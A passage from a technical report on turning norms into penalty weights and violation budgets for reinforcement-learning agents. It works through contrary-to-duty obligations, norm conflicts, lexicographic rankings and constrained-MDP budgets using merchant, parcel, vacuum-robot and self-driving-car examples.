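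With separate costs, a merchant that stays out of danger pays 0. One that enters and surrenders pays w₁, and one that enters and fights pays w₁ + w₂. As long as both weights are positive,

0 < w₁ < w₁ + w₂

so the three outcomes are in the right order without any tuning. (Budgets don't guarantee this, because a budget shared by both norms can cancel the secondary duty.) The size of the weights matters only because the merchant also cares about its reward.

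The primary duty has by far the smaller weight. Each weight only has to exceed what the merchant can gain from violating that duty, and the duty to surrender also makes dangerous areas less profitable. The weights therefore don't have to reflect that most people would consider killing much worse than failing to kill gently.

The prices from the cut-down map show how this works. Suppose there is a rock just before the optional area, worth 50 points on extraction and 100 at the market, and the merchant is carrying nothing else. Ignore discounting and the punishment for unloading away from the market. The merchant has these options:

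| Choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 |
| Enter and fight | 150 − w₁ − w₂ |
| Enter and surrender | 50 − w₁ |

Without a duty to surrender, w₂ is 0, and the ban needs a weight above 150 to keep the merchant out. If w₂ is 120, fighting is worth less than surrendering, and a weight just above 50 is enough. The published weights fit this pattern. In the 2025 paper, the ban needs a weight of 2.9 alongside the duty to surrender, but 57.5 in another experiment that pairs it with the sunset norm. The experiments also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

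The 2025 method lets a designer rank norms by priority, but the paper notes that the ranking doesn't matter here because the same policy minimizes violations of each norm. Surrendering the goods doesn't put the merchant in any more danger than fighting, and staying out of the optional area can't violate the duty to surrender.

The optional area also shows why resets matter. Without them, the merchant would lose 5 points at every step after entering the unavoidable area, wherever it went. It would therefore enter the optional area whenever the extra resources were worth more than the goods it had to give up. The duty to surrender would have the same weakness, because after one fight the penalty of 120 would recur at every step and no longer deter the merchant from fighting again.

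With resets, the merchant is penalized for each step it spends in danger rather than for each area it enters. If unloading takes one step and leaving takes another, the penalty for a crossing is 10 points instead of 5. Fighting takes just as long, so this doesn't affect the choice between fighting and unloading. But a merchant that keeps trying to escape loses 5 more points for each attempt, on top of 120 for each step without unloading.

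### Chains of repairs

Violating a secondary duty can trigger another one. *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Kharraz et al.) discusses a customer who should accept a parcel on the day of delivery. A customer who doesn't can make up for this by collecting the parcel from the post office within seven days of receiving a notice. This report adds a third duty to the example: a customer who doesn't collect the parcel must pay a storage fee within 30 days of the delivery.

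A single automaton can track the whole chain if its charges depend on its moves instead of on a final state:

```
                  day ends          week ends         month ends
     delivery     charge w₁         charge w₂         charge w₃
q₀ ───────────► q₁ ───────────► q₂ ───────────► q₃ ───────────► q₀
                │               │               │
                │ accepts       │ collects      │ pays fee
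                ▼               ▼               ▼
                q₀              q₀              q₀
```

In state q₀ the customer has no duty. In q₁ the customer must accept the parcel, in q₂ collect it, and in q₃ pay the fee. Fulfilling the current duty returns the automaton to q₀ at no cost. Missing a deadline incurs a cost and moves the automaton to the state for the next duty.

| What the customer does | Total cost |
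|---|---|
| Accepts the parcel on the day | 0 |
| Misses it, but collects it in time | w₁ |
| Doesn't collect it, but pays the fee | w₁ + w₂ |
| Does none of these | w₁ + w₂ + w₃ |

The totals again increase for any positive weights, as they would for a chain of any length. Weak compliance doesn't account for the fee in the third row. Missing the delivery triggers only the duty to collect the parcel, and this customer has violated that duty too. The customer therefore isn't weakly compliant by the 2022 definition, whether or not they pay the fee.

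It is possible to use a separate automaton for each duty, as the restraining-bolt papers do, but the formulas get longer with each link. The merchant's duty to surrender has a simple trigger because the game supplies the labels at_danger and attack. There may be no label for "missed the delivery", so the violation specification for the duty to collect has to describe the missed delivery as well:

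◇(delivery ∧ (¬accepted U (day_over ∧ (¬collected U week_over))))

The formula for the storage fee would need a third "until" inside the other two. The automaton also needs labels such as week_over. If the environment doesn't provide them, the automaton must count the days itself, with a state for each one. A 30-day limit then adds about 30 states and makes the product process several times larger.

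Discounting affects when the customer makes a repair. Suppose a trip to the post office takes 10 points of effort and γ is 0.9 per day. Discounted to today, the trip counts as 9 points if the customer goes tomorrow and 4.78 if they go in seven days. If w₂ is large enough to make the trip worthwhile, the customer will leave it until the last permitted day. This is legal, but it leaves no margin if the post office is closed.

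### Repairs that settle the matter

So far, a repaired violation has always had a cost, but in some areas of law a repair is supposed to settle the matter completely. Governatori's compensation operator, ⊗, is designed for such norms. The expression a ⊗ b means that a is obligatory, but if someone violates a, b becomes obligatory and compensates for the violation. In Governatori's invented Privacy Act, for example, destroying illegally collected information before anyone accesses it compensates for collecting it.

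Neufeld and colleagues note that weak compliance suits this kind of law but not the gentle murder case, since a duty to kill gently shouldn't give anyone a licence to kill. The two kinds of norm need different costs:

| What the agent does | Compensation | Moral duty |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with the primary duty | 0 | 0 |
| Violates it and makes the repair | 0 | w₁ |
| Violates it and doesn't make the repair | w₂ | w₁ + w₂ |

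When the repair compensates for the violation, one violation specification is enough, and it becomes true only when the agent has missed both the primary duty and the repair. In a longer chain of repairs, only the last failure incurs a penalty. A moral duty needs a separate penalty for the original violation, which the agent incurs whatever it does next.

Suppose a merchant's contract requires delivery by Friday and, if the delivery is late, 30 points in damages. Another customer offers 50 points for work that would make the delivery late. If paying the damages fully makes up for the lateness, the merchant accepts the offer and gains 20 points. If lateness also has a violation cost of 40, accepting would mean an overall loss of 20 points, so the merchant delivers on time. The damages belong in the reward because the merchant actually loses that money. Including them in the violation cost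 as well would count them twice.

It is simpler to wait until the repair deadline and charge the agent only if it has not made the repair than to charge it at the time of the violation and refund it later. The refund has the same flaw as the offsets used for permissions, because discounting shrinks the later amount more. With γ = 0.9 and a repair five steps after the violation, a refund of 169.35 would be needed to balance a charge of 100, and any other delay would need a different refund.

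The wording of a norm often doesn't settle which scheme is right. Under the Privacy Act, a company that collected everything and destroyed it unread would have a cost of 0, which the lawmakers may or may not have intended. Even in the parcel example, where nothing morally serious is at stake, Kharraz et al. say that accepting the delivery on the day is preferred to collecting it later. A small positive w₁ can express this preference, while setting w₁ to 0 makes the two options equally good under the norms.

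### When the secondary duty comes first

In the parcel and merchant examples, the agent can see that it has violated the primary duty by the time it has to act on the secondary one. Chisholm's example is harder because Jones has to tell his neighbours before he goes. Suppose he can tell them on Monday and should visit on Friday. On Monday, nobody knows whether he will violate his duty to go.

One way to deal with Chisholm's puzzle is to attach dates to the obligations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of a promise that somebody should keep on Friday. Dates work well if the secondary duty is to apologise on Saturday for breaking it, because the duty to keep the promise applies only until Friday and the two duties don't clash.

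Dates alone don't help with gentle murder, where killing and killing gently happen at the same time, or with Chisholm's original example, where "tell them" and "don't tell them" both apply to Jones on Monday. *The Temporal Analysis of Chisholm's Paradox* (van der Torre and Tan, 1998) extends the temporal analysis with a logic that combines temporal and preferential notions. A weighted automaton also combines both, since its transitions track time and its weights rank outcomes.

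The automaton can't charge Jones on Monday for telling his neighbours, because he may still go. The violation specification for telling them and then not going is

◇(tell ∧ (¬go U friday_over))

The automaton's state records that Jones has told them, and it signals a violation only when Friday ends without a visit. An earlier penalty would be for a violation that might never happen.

A theorem prover that evaluates Monday by itself makes this mistake, because Neufeld's translation counts any absent label as false. Jones isn't visiting anyone on Monday, so the prover would treat "Jones doesn't go" as a fact, derive a duty not to tell, and penalise him for telling his neighbours even if he later went as promised.

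Although the cost falls on Friday, it can still influence what Jones does on Monday, because a Q-value includes expected future costs. Let p be the probability that he will go. His expected costs, all due on Friday, are:

- if he tells them: (1 − p)(w₁ + w₃)
- if he doesn't: p w₂ + (1 − p) w₁

Telling the neighbours has a lower expected penalty if p, the probability that Jones will go, is greater than w₃ / (w₂ + w₃). With a weight of 10 for an unannounced visit and 30 for a false promise to come, Jones should tell them if he is more than 75% likely to go. Chisholm's sentences contain no probabilities, but a learning agent has to act on some estimate of its own future behaviour.

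The early act can also change what Jones does later. Suppose that staying at home on Friday is worth 60 points to him, and the weight for not going is 50. If he plans ahead, his best option is to say nothing and stay at home, for a net gain of 10. But if he has already told his neighbours, staying at home loses him 80 points and leaves him 20 points worse off than going, so the norm about telling gives him an extra reason to go. A designer who wants Jones to go in every case can't rely on this and has to raise the weight for not going above 60.

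The specification also has the same form as the one for an achievement obligation, with telling as the trigger and the end of Friday as the deadline. It would therefore fit the norm "if you tell them you are coming, you must go" equally well. Chisholm's norm makes telling the wrongful act, and this one makes staying at home the wrongful act, but the cost falls on the same traces at the same time. An agent trained on either norm would behave the same way. Someone who wanted to know what Jones had done wrong couldn't find out from the violation cost.

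Gabbay (2012), in *Temporal deontic logic for the generalised chisholm set of contrary to duty*, studies longer chains of contrary-to-duty obligations, in which each act may come before or after the previous one. The logic includes a "yesterday" operator, which an automaton replaces with extra states. When an act comes before the violation that would make it wrong, the automaton needs a state that records the act until the violation happens or becomes impossible.

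## Conflicting norms and the choice of weights

Jones could have satisfied all of Chisholm's norms by going and telling his neighbours. If the merchant must reach the market before sunset and stay out of danger, but every road to the market crosses a dangerous square, it cannot satisfy both norms.

In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) define a conflict logically, as a case where φ and ψ are each obligatory but are not possible together. In standard deontic logic, one such conflict makes everything obligatory. They avoid this by adding a principle that an agent may ignore the weaker of two conflicting obligations.

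Whether an agent can comply with several norms together depends on its environment. The merchant's two norms, for example, would be compatible on a map with a safe road. Norms therefore conflict in a decision process if no single policy minimises every norm's expected violation count.

In a normative deadlock, every available action violates some norm. A conflict can occur without a deadlock. At home, for example, the merchant will have to violate one of the norms by sunset, but its next move need not violate any. A deadlock can also occur without a conflict, as when a merchant subject only to the ban on danger is on an unavoidable dangerous square.

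### Suspending a norm or paying for its violation

A designer can use the logic to resolve a conflict between norms, for instance with the superiority relation of defeasible deontic logic. The weaker norm then doesn't apply, so acting against it carries no penalty. The designer can instead leave both norms in force and give each a penalty weight, so that violating the weaker one still carries a penalty.

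If a rule lifts the ban on entering dangerous areas whenever the merchant still has to visit the market, the merchant can enter both the unavoidable dangerous area and the optional one, where it can gather more resources, without penalty. With penalty weights, each entry incurs the same penalty, so the merchant still has a reason to avoid the optional area. A narrower rule could lift the ban only on the square the merchant has to cross, but whoever writes it needs to know the map.

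Settling the conflict in the logic works better for foreseeable exceptions. An ambulance that runs a red light in an emergency has done nothing wrong, so penalising it would misrepresent the law. But someone who breaks a promise to help an accident victim may still owe an apology. If the duty to apologise applies only when a promise is violated, suspending the promise removes that duty too.

### A robot that pays to suspend its norms

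Despite using the word "suspend", Kasenberg and Scheutz settle conflicts by weights. Each norm in their system is a pair of a positive weight and a temporal-logic formula that the agent should make true. The planner works as follows:

1. It turns each formula into an automaton and joins the automata to a model of the environment.
2. At every step, the agent either keeps or suspends each norm. If it keeps the norm, the automaton reads the current labels as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it is and the agent pays the norm's weight.
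3. The planner finds the actions with the lowest expected discounted total of these payments, among those that lead to a part of the environment where the agent can satisfy the formulas from then on, apart from the suspended steps.
4. As the run goes on, the agent works out again which past suspensions would explain its history most cheaply.

They tested the planner on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in a home with one human. Its norms were to keep all rooms clean (weight 1), not to talk to humans who are speaking (5), to avoid damage to itself (200) and to prevent injuries to humans (40,000). With γ = 0.99, the main choices had these costs:

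| Situation | Option | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that evaporates in three steps | Wait | 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.97 |
| | Vacuum it and get damaged | 200 |
| Broken glass, with no way to warn the human | Leave it for one step | at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001 |
| | Vacuum it and get damaged | 200 |
| Broken glass, with the human on the phone next door | Warn the human and leave the glass | 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96 |
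| | Vacuum it and get damaged | 200 |

The human moves between rooms with probability 0.125 at each step, and there is a 0.8 probability that the human is still on the phone when the robot arrives. The robot waited for the puddle to dry, vacuumed up the glass when it couldn't warn anyone, and interrupted the phone call when it could.

The last decision depends heavily on the discount factor. Leaving the glass on the floor forever costs 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here. With γ = 0.995 and the same norms and weights, it would cost 200, the warning would bring the total to 203.98, and the robot would damage itself to clean the floor. Kasenberg and Scheutz themselves call the discounting of future wrongs debatable.

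The weights don't amount to a strict ranking either. Other things being equal, the robot would accept a one-off 0.4% chance of injuring someone, at an expected cost of 160, to avoid certain damage to itself.

Suspending a norm has much the same effect as resetting a violation automaton, and has the same weakness when the norm is triggered by an event. If a guard who must shut the door during an alarm suspends the norm only at the step when the alarm sounds, the automaton never reads the alarm. The guard is penalized once and can then leave the door open without further penalty.

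The method also lacks several things a learning agent needs. Its planner requires a complete model of the environment, and its decision process contains no task reward, although a designer could use one to choose among the actions the planner allows. Neufeld and colleagues add that the paper doesn't mention contrary-to-duty obligations or permissions. The computation grows exponentially with the number of norms because each norm adds automaton states and doubles the number of possible actions, so ten norms produce 1,024 versions of each original action.

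Finally, somebody has to supply the weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz present an algorithm in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* that infers them from observed behaviour. This helps if the designer has a well-behaved agent to observe. Otherwise, the designer may know only which norms matter more, but not by how much.

### From a ranking to penalty weights

Neufeld and colleagues introduced the ordered normative restraining bolt in 2025 as a set of violation specifications with a strict priority order instead of weights. Each norm i has its own value function Vᵢ, the negative of the expected discounted number of violations.

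The ranking selects a policy lexicographically. It first keeps the policies with the highest V₁ in every state. Among these, it keeps the ones with the highest V₂, and so on down the list, with the agent's task last. At least one policy always remains, even if the norms conflict.

Ordinary Q-learning needs a single reward, however, so the researchers convert the ranking into penalty weights before training. The following example shows how. It uses trading returns invented to reproduce their published weights, ignores discounting, and counts one violation per dangerous area.

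| Policy | Sunset violations | Danger violations | Return from trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross one dangerous area | 0 | 1 | 42 |
| Cross both | 0 | 2 | 99.5 |

If the sunset norm ranks first, it rules out staying near home. The ban on danger then rules out crossing both areas, so the merchant should cross one.

In a real game, nobody starts with such a table, but convex hull value iteration can compute it. Ordinary value iteration stores one number per state, the best return found so far, and repeatedly updates it from the values of the next states. The convex hull version stores a set of vectors per state, and each vector has one entry for each norm and one for the task. It updates whole sets and discards any vector that no choice of weights would make the best. For example, it would discard the vector for a policy that crossed both areas but earned only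 42, because crossing one area earns as much with fewer violations.

If π* is the selected policy, the linear program for the smallest sufficient weights is:

minimise r₁ + … + r_N

subject to w · V(π*) ≥ w · V(π) + ε for every other policy π in the set, and every rᵢ > 0

Here w = (r₁, …, r_N, 1), the final 1 is the weight of the task, and ε is a small positive margin. For the merchant, the constraints are:

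- Crossing one area must beat staying near home: 42 − r_danger ≥ −r_sunset + ε
- Crossing one area must beat crossing both: 42 − r_danger ≥ 99.5 − 2r_danger + ε

The second constraint requires r_danger to be at least 57.5 plus the margin. The first then requires r_sunset to be at least 15.5 (57.5 − 42) plus twice the margin. Without a margin, all three policies would score −15.5 and the merchant could choose any of them.

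Neufeld and colleagues report weights of 15.5 for the sunset norm and 57.5 for the ban on danger. After 10,000 training episodes, their merchant crossed the first dangerous area, reached the market before sunset, and avoided the second area.

### Why the higher-ranked norm gets the smaller weight

As with the duty to surrender goods, each weight only has to exceed what the merchant gains from a violation. For the ban on danger, that gain is the resources in the second area, worth 57.5 points in the example. For the sunset norm, it is the benefit of staying home, which exists only because crossing loses the merchant 57.5 points and trading recovers just 42 of them.

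Changing the reward that one norm must outweigh also changes the weight the other norm needs. If the second area held 100 more points of ore, the ban would need a weight of 157.5, and the sunset norm would need 115.5 instead of 15.5, even though nothing about reaching the market had changed.

If the ranking were reversed, the ban would need less weight in first place than it does in second. The right policy would then be to stay near home. A weight just above 49.75 for the ban, with almost no weight for the sunset norm, would be enough, because the penalty for crossing both areas would exceed the 99.5 points it earns.

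In this example, no weight on the ban alone could make the merchant cross exactly once. Below 49.75 it would cross both areas, and above 49.75 it would stay home. The sunset norm makes a single crossing possible by penalizing the merchant for staying home.

It follows that nobody can read a ranking off the weights. Somebody who saw only 15.5 and 57.5 would probably guess that the merchant cares more about danger than about the deadline. Watching the merchant wouldn't settle the matter, because many pairs of weights produce the same behaviour, including 200 for the sunset norm and 100 for the ban. (A budget on violations also has an implied price, called a Lagrange multiplier, which depends on the environment in a similar way.)

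The usual method ties weights to rank. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) describes it as giving the i-th of m objectives a weight of B^(m−i), where B is a large constant. With the merchant's two norms and its task, B = 100 gives weights of 10,000, 100 and 1, which work. B = 10 gives 100, 10 and 1, which are in the right order, but the merchant crosses both areas because a penalty of 10 is too small to offset 57.5 points.

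In a similar case from driving, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, studied a simulated car that plans its next three seconds ten times a second, under rules that rank safety first, then law, then comfort. The usual weights were in the ratio 100:10:1, but the weights they calculated from recorded drives were nearly equal in nine of eleven types of traffic scene. Where the data put a lower limit on the comfort weight, that limit was about 89, while the usual weighting gave comfort 10.

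The typical set of those calculated weights was already wrong at the next planning step, and no single set reproduced the ranking at all the sampled moments of a drive. The merchant's weights stay valid longer because they apply to one policy for the whole game on a fixed map, but they are also specific to that map and its prices.

### The price of the calculation

Computing the weights for the merchant's two conflicting norms took about 2.5 hours on one server core and used up to 256 GB of memory. The other norm sets in the paper needed only a laptop with 16 GB. This is probably in part because those sets contain only punctual norms, whose automata add no states.

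The difficulty is that many policies might be best for some choice of weights. In the worst case, their number is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, which is already about 10¹⁸ with eight actions and twenty states. Most of these policies never come up in practice, and the computation has to run only once, but Neufeld and colleagues still describe it as demanding.

Another problem is that value iteration needs the probabilities of moving from state to state, which Q-learning is supposed to do without. By the time the algorithm has found the weights, it has already computed the value of the policy that the agent is meant to learn from them. This seems hard to justify as a practical method, and is more useful for checking what the right weights are in a game small enough to solve.

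A designer who can solve the game could also skip the weights. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes the standard way. The planner minimises violations of the top rule, adds the result as a constraint, minimises violations of the next rule, and so on. It solves one problem per rule, and each added constraint makes the next problem harder.

### When finite weights can reproduce a ranking

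In a strict ranking, the top norm is infinitely more important than the rest, but finite weights can reproduce the ranking if there are finitely many policies to compare. The task gets a weight of 1, the lowest norm a weight of b, the next b², and so on. Let δ be the smallest nonzero difference between two policies in their violations of any norm, and D the largest difference on any norm or on the task.

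Suppose the highest-ranked norm on which two policies differ has weight bᵏ. The policy that does better on this norm gains at least δbᵏ. Its losses on everything below come to at most D(bᵏ⁻¹ + … + b + 1), which is less than Dbᵏ/(b − 1). The gain therefore outweighs the losses whenever

b ≥ 1 + D/δ

In the merchant's table, δ is 1 and D is 99.5, so any b of at least 100.5 works. This bound is much higher than the merchant needs, but finding it doesn't require listing the policies.

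Sherali and Soyster studied how rankings relate to weighted sums in *Preemptive and nonpreemptive multi-objective programming* (1983). Neufeld and colleagues (2026) use it to conclude that every b above some threshold b₀ reproduces the ranking. For linear programs, *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) calls the equivalence well known. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the same argument from the first nonzero difference for a linear program with finitely many corner points. The argument also applies to a decision process with finitely many states and actions, because such a process has finitely many deterministic policies and mixing them only averages their values.

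The required weights can still be enormous, because discounting makes some differences tiny. With γ = 0.9, a violation at step 50 counts for about 0.005 of an immediate one. The weight would have to be about 9,700 to deter an agent from taking 50 points now when doing so leads to a violation 50 steps later. Small probabilities also shrink differences and so can require large weights.

Finite weights may not work when the range of choices is continuous. Suppose a driver gains x points by exceeding the speed limit by x km/h, and the penalty is wx². The best choice is x = 1/(2w). With a weight of 10, the driver still exceeds the limit by 0.05 km/h, and a larger weight reduces the excess but never to zero. If the penalty is wx instead, any weight above 1 stops the speeding completely. Hajieghrary and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast and cite older counterexamples where no finite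 weights reproduce the ranking. A violation cost that is either 0 or 1 avoids the problem with the squared penalty, unless the agent can adjust the *probability* of a violation in the same way.

### The car that never leaves the garage

Suppose a self-driving car's top-ranked norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, which the car can avoid entirely by staying in the garage. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) point out that a strict ranking then keeps the car in the garage forever, whatever the passenger wants.

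If a trip is worth 20 points and the chance of a collision is one in a million, the car drives as long as the penalty weight for a collision is below 20 million. A weight of 1 million, for example, makes the expected penalty 1 point. Only weights above 20 million reproduce the strict ranking, but they make the car useless because it then refuses the trip.

Lower-ranked norms affect the agent's choice only among policies that tie exactly on every norm above them. Ties are common in the merchant's deterministic game, since many routes cross exactly one dangerous area. In a random environment, almost any two policies differ slightly in their risk of violating the top norm, and that difference alone determines which one the agent prefers. A car with this ranking might ignore every parking rule to reduce its collision risk by one in a billion.

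A defender of strict rankings could answer that the norm is badly stated. Few people think that drivers must minimize the risk of collisions, and a ranking whose top norm is "keep the risk below one in a million" would let the car out. This is the idea behind the thresholds in lexicographic Q-learning. It works, but the designer must then choose the threshold, and the car has no reason to reduce the risk further once the threshold is met.

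### Searching for weights with a softer ranking

Neufeld and colleagues (2026) give up both the strict ranking and the exact computation. They try out combinations of penalty weights, train agents with each, and score the resulting behaviour. A standard optimisation program uses the scores to decide which weights to try next. The score of a policy is

ζ = E[G] / r_max + Σᵢ b^rank(i) × (1 − E[violᵢ] / Mᵢ)

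where G is the return from the task, r_max the highest possible return, violᵢ the number of violations of norm i in a game, and Mᵢ the most violations possible. Higher ranks mean more important norms, and two norms can share a rank. The numbers b^rank(i) only judge the finished policy. The agent trains with the penalty weights rᵢ, which are separate numbers.

A very large b reproduces the strict ranking, and a smaller one softens it. Suppose two policies earn the same return, and the more important norm has rank 2 and the other rank 1:

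| Policy | Violations of the rank 2 norm (share of maximum) | Violations of the rank 1 norm (share of maximum) | Norm part of the score, b = 10 | Norm part of the score, b = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 60% | 95 + 4 = 99 | 9,500 + 40 = 9,540 |
| B | 4% | 90% | 96 + 1 = 97 | 9,600 + 10 = 9,610 |

With b = 10, policy A wins, because a large improvement on the lesser norm makes up for a slight loss on the greater one. The choice switches to B when b exceeds 30. (In the Pac-Man tests, too, raising b helped the top norm a little and hurt the lower one a lot.)

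If the ranking is soft enough, the car will drive rather than stay parked. If collisions are the only norm, with rank 1, and a trip earns 80% of the maximum return and can involve at most one collision, driving scores higher than parking whenever b times the collision risk is below 0.8. For a risk of one in a million, this holds for any b below 800,000. But with b = 10, the value used in the Pac-Man search, the car would drive even if 7% of its trips ended in a collision. A base that suits an arcade game could therefore be disastrous on a road, and the formula includes no check for this.

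Dividing by the maximum number of violations also affects the relative weights of the norms. If b = 10 and the agent can violate the rank 2 norm once per game and the rank 1 norm four times, one rank 2 violation lowers the score by 100 points and one rank 1 violation lowers it by 2.5. The ratio is therefore 40 rather than 10. Designers can treat b as the ratio between violations of neighbouring ranks only if the maximums are equal.

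Because this score is itself a weighted sum, a perfect learner wouldn't need the search. Multiplying ζ by r_max shows that, apart from discounting, the highest score comes from training with

rᵢ = b^rank(i) × r_max / Mᵢ

Real training is imperfect, though, and the search measures what agents learn with a given set of weights. It can also handle scores that aren't weighted sums, such as one that rejects any policy with more than a certain number of violations.

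When the researchers returned to the merchant and searched for weights, they found different ones from those of the linear program, but the merchant learned the same policy. The example above suggests this would happen, because the linear program looks for the smallest weights and many larger ones work equally well.

The search also takes a lot of computation. For each set of norms in Pac-Man, it tried 100 combinations of weights and trained five agents with each. An agent that needs 20 million training steps takes about 5 hours on one processor core, so the search takes about 2,500 core-hours for the hardest sets. That is a thousand times the merchant's 2.5 hours, but convex hull value iteration wouldn't be feasible for Pac-Man.

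The search is also limited to policies that some set of penalty weights would produce. If the ban on danger is the only norm and the returns are those in the merchant's table, the search would never find a merchant that crosses exactly one area, even if the designer wrote a score that favours doing so. The designer would have to add another norm, such as the deadline at sunset.

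## What a budget on violations can and cannot express

A budget limits the *expected* number of violations, so allowing one violation per game does not make the merchant cross exactly one dangerous area every time. No penalty weight on the ban alone can do this either. With the same returns as before (0 for staying near home, 42 for crossing one area and 99.5 for crossing both), the merchant does best by tossing a coin before each game, crossing both areas on heads and staying near home on tails. It then averages one violation and 49.75 points per game, more than the 42 points it would earn by crossing one area every time.

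### From a budget to a penalty weight

The usual way to solve a constrained Markov decision process, which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, gives each budget dᵢ a number λᵢ called a Lagrange multiplier. The problem becomes

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [ V_R(π) − Σᵢ λᵢ (V_Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ) ]

where V_R(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π and V_Cᵢ(π) its expected discounted violation cost for norm i. Once the multipliers are fixed, each λᵢdᵢ is a constant, so the agent only has to maximise R − Σᵢ λᵢCᵢ. That is the same penalised reward as in a normative restraining bolt, with λᵢ in place of the penalty weight.

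What differs is which number the designer fixes. Neufeld and colleagues fix the weights before training, and the number of violations follows. With a budget, the designer fixes the number of violations, and the training algorithm looks for the weight. After each batch of games it makes the update

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η(Ĉᵢ − dᵢ))

where Ĉᵢ is the average number of violations in the batch and η a step size. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds its budget and falls while it has some to spare. Its final value is the price of the budget, meaning the extra reward that one more permitted violation would bring.

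For the merchant, that weight is 49.75, where staying at home and crossing both areas score the same. Setting the weight to 49.75 doesn't make the merchant choose between them at random, and at any other weight it does the same thing in every game, so no fixed weight makes it average one violation.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show the same thing with a patrolling agent. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves at every step solves the problem. With fixed weights, the agent ignores one of the regions, except at one exact pair of weights, where every policy scores equally well, including those that break the requirements.

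Their solution is to keep updating the multipliers after training, and to train the agent to act well for any value of them. A merchant with this design and a step size of 1 would cross both areas when its multiplier is 49.5. The two violations would raise the multiplier to 50.5, so the merchant would stay at home in the next game, which would bring the multiplier back to 49.5. The merchant would alternate this way forever and meet its budget on average. The multiplier records how far the agent is over or under its budget.

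### Budgets for a duty and its repair

A contrary-to-duty obligation adds another cost to limit. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. The merchant can avoid a dangerous area, enter it and surrender its goods, or enter it and fight. Entering is a primary violation, and entering without surrendering is also an unrepaired violation. There is no discounting.

| Policy | Reward | Primary violations | Unrepaired violations | Score with weights 25 and 50 |
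|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Enter and surrender | 80 | 1 | 0 | 55 |
| Enter and fight | 120 | 1 | 1 | 45 |

Penalty weights of 25 and 50 put the policies in the right order, as would any weights above 20 and 40.

Now suppose the designer drops the weights and sets one pooled budget of 0.5 violations per game, counting both kinds. The merchant could surrender in half of its games and avoid the area in the rest, for an average reward of 70. It could also use the same budget to fight in a quarter of its games and avoid the area in the rest, for an average of 75. Compared with avoiding the area, fighting earns 60 extra points for two violations, or 30 per violation, while surrendering earns only 20 for one. The merchant therefore never surrenders, whatever the size of the budget, even though each violation of the secondary duty counts in full.

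The designer could make an unrepaired violation count for more within the pool. If it counts as three units, fighting uses four units and earns 15 points per unit, so the merchant surrenders. An unrepaired violation must count for more than twice as much as an entry, because fighting adds 40 points, twice the 20 gained by entering. To find this threshold, the designer needs the same information about rewards as for setting weights.

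Separate budgets work better. With limits of 0.5 on entries and 0.1 on unrepaired violations, the merchant surrenders in 40% of its games, fights in 10% and earns 74. The secondary duty now affects what the merchant does, but the merchant still ignores it in a fifth of the games where it applies.

To control that fraction directly, the designer can cap the unrepaired share of entries at 10%. The merchant then fights in only 5% of its games and earns 72. This is still an ordinary budget, because the cap amounts to

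(unrepaired violations) − 0.1 × (primary violations) ≤ 0

In this sum a fight counts as 0.9 and a surrender as −0.1, and the negative cost causes much the same trouble as offsets did for permissions. Nine surrenders offset one fight, so if the merchant can enter with a single cheap piece of wood and give it up, nine such trips let it fight over a full load. The limit of 0.5 on entries restricts how often it can do this. Without the limit, the merchant would enter in every game, fight in one out of ten and earn 84.

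| Limits | Avoids | Surrenders | Fights | Reward | Unrepaired share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 0.5 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 75 | 100% |
| Separate, 0.5 and 0.1 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 74 | 20% |
| Entries 0.5, unrepaired share 10% | 50% | 45% | 5% | 72 | 10% |

In every row the merchant enters the dangerous area, although it could always stay out, because violations within the budget carry no penalty. A ban with a budget of 0.5 is closer to a permission to enter in some games than to a ban. A budget of 0 on entries would restore the ban, but the merchant would then never enter, and the limit on unrepaired violations would have no effect, just as the secondary duty had none in a formula for full compliance.

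*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on pooled budgets in practice. The benchmark contains 98 variations on the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Each variation has a ranked list of norms, such as "don't harm a human by direct action" above "minimise the number of humans harmed". The ranks become weights (200 and 1 for a list of two norms), and the weighted violations add up to a single cost. Two of the agents trained with a limit on this cost, one by constrained policy optimisation and the other by adjusting a Lagrange multiplier. A third subtracted a fixed multiple of the cost from its reward.

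The agent with the fixed penalty had the best moral score in all 14 reported combinations of scenario and norm list. In the classic case with one lever, it scored 0.935 out of 1. Constrained policy optimisation scored 0.890, the Lagrangian agent 0.024, and a random agent 0.297. The Lagrangian agent did worse than random in 13 of the 14 combinations.

These results don't show that budgets are a bad idea in general. The scoring favours penalties, because the moral score is a weighted sum that improves with every reduction in violations, while an agent with a budget has no reason to reduce them further once it is under the limit. The two budgeted agents also performed very differently from each other, which suggests that the training algorithm is part of the problem. Dilemmas may be another cause, because if somebody gets hurt whatever the agent does, it cannot meet a limit set below that unavoidable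 harm.

### When nobody can meet the budget

Suppose the safe road closes and the merchant has to enter the dangerous area. Every game then contains one primary violation, so no policy meets a budget of 0.5. The constrained problem has no solution and provides no basis for choosing surrender over fighting, even though the secondary duty exists for this situation. With weights of 25 and 50 instead of a budget, surrendering still beats fighting by 55 to 45.

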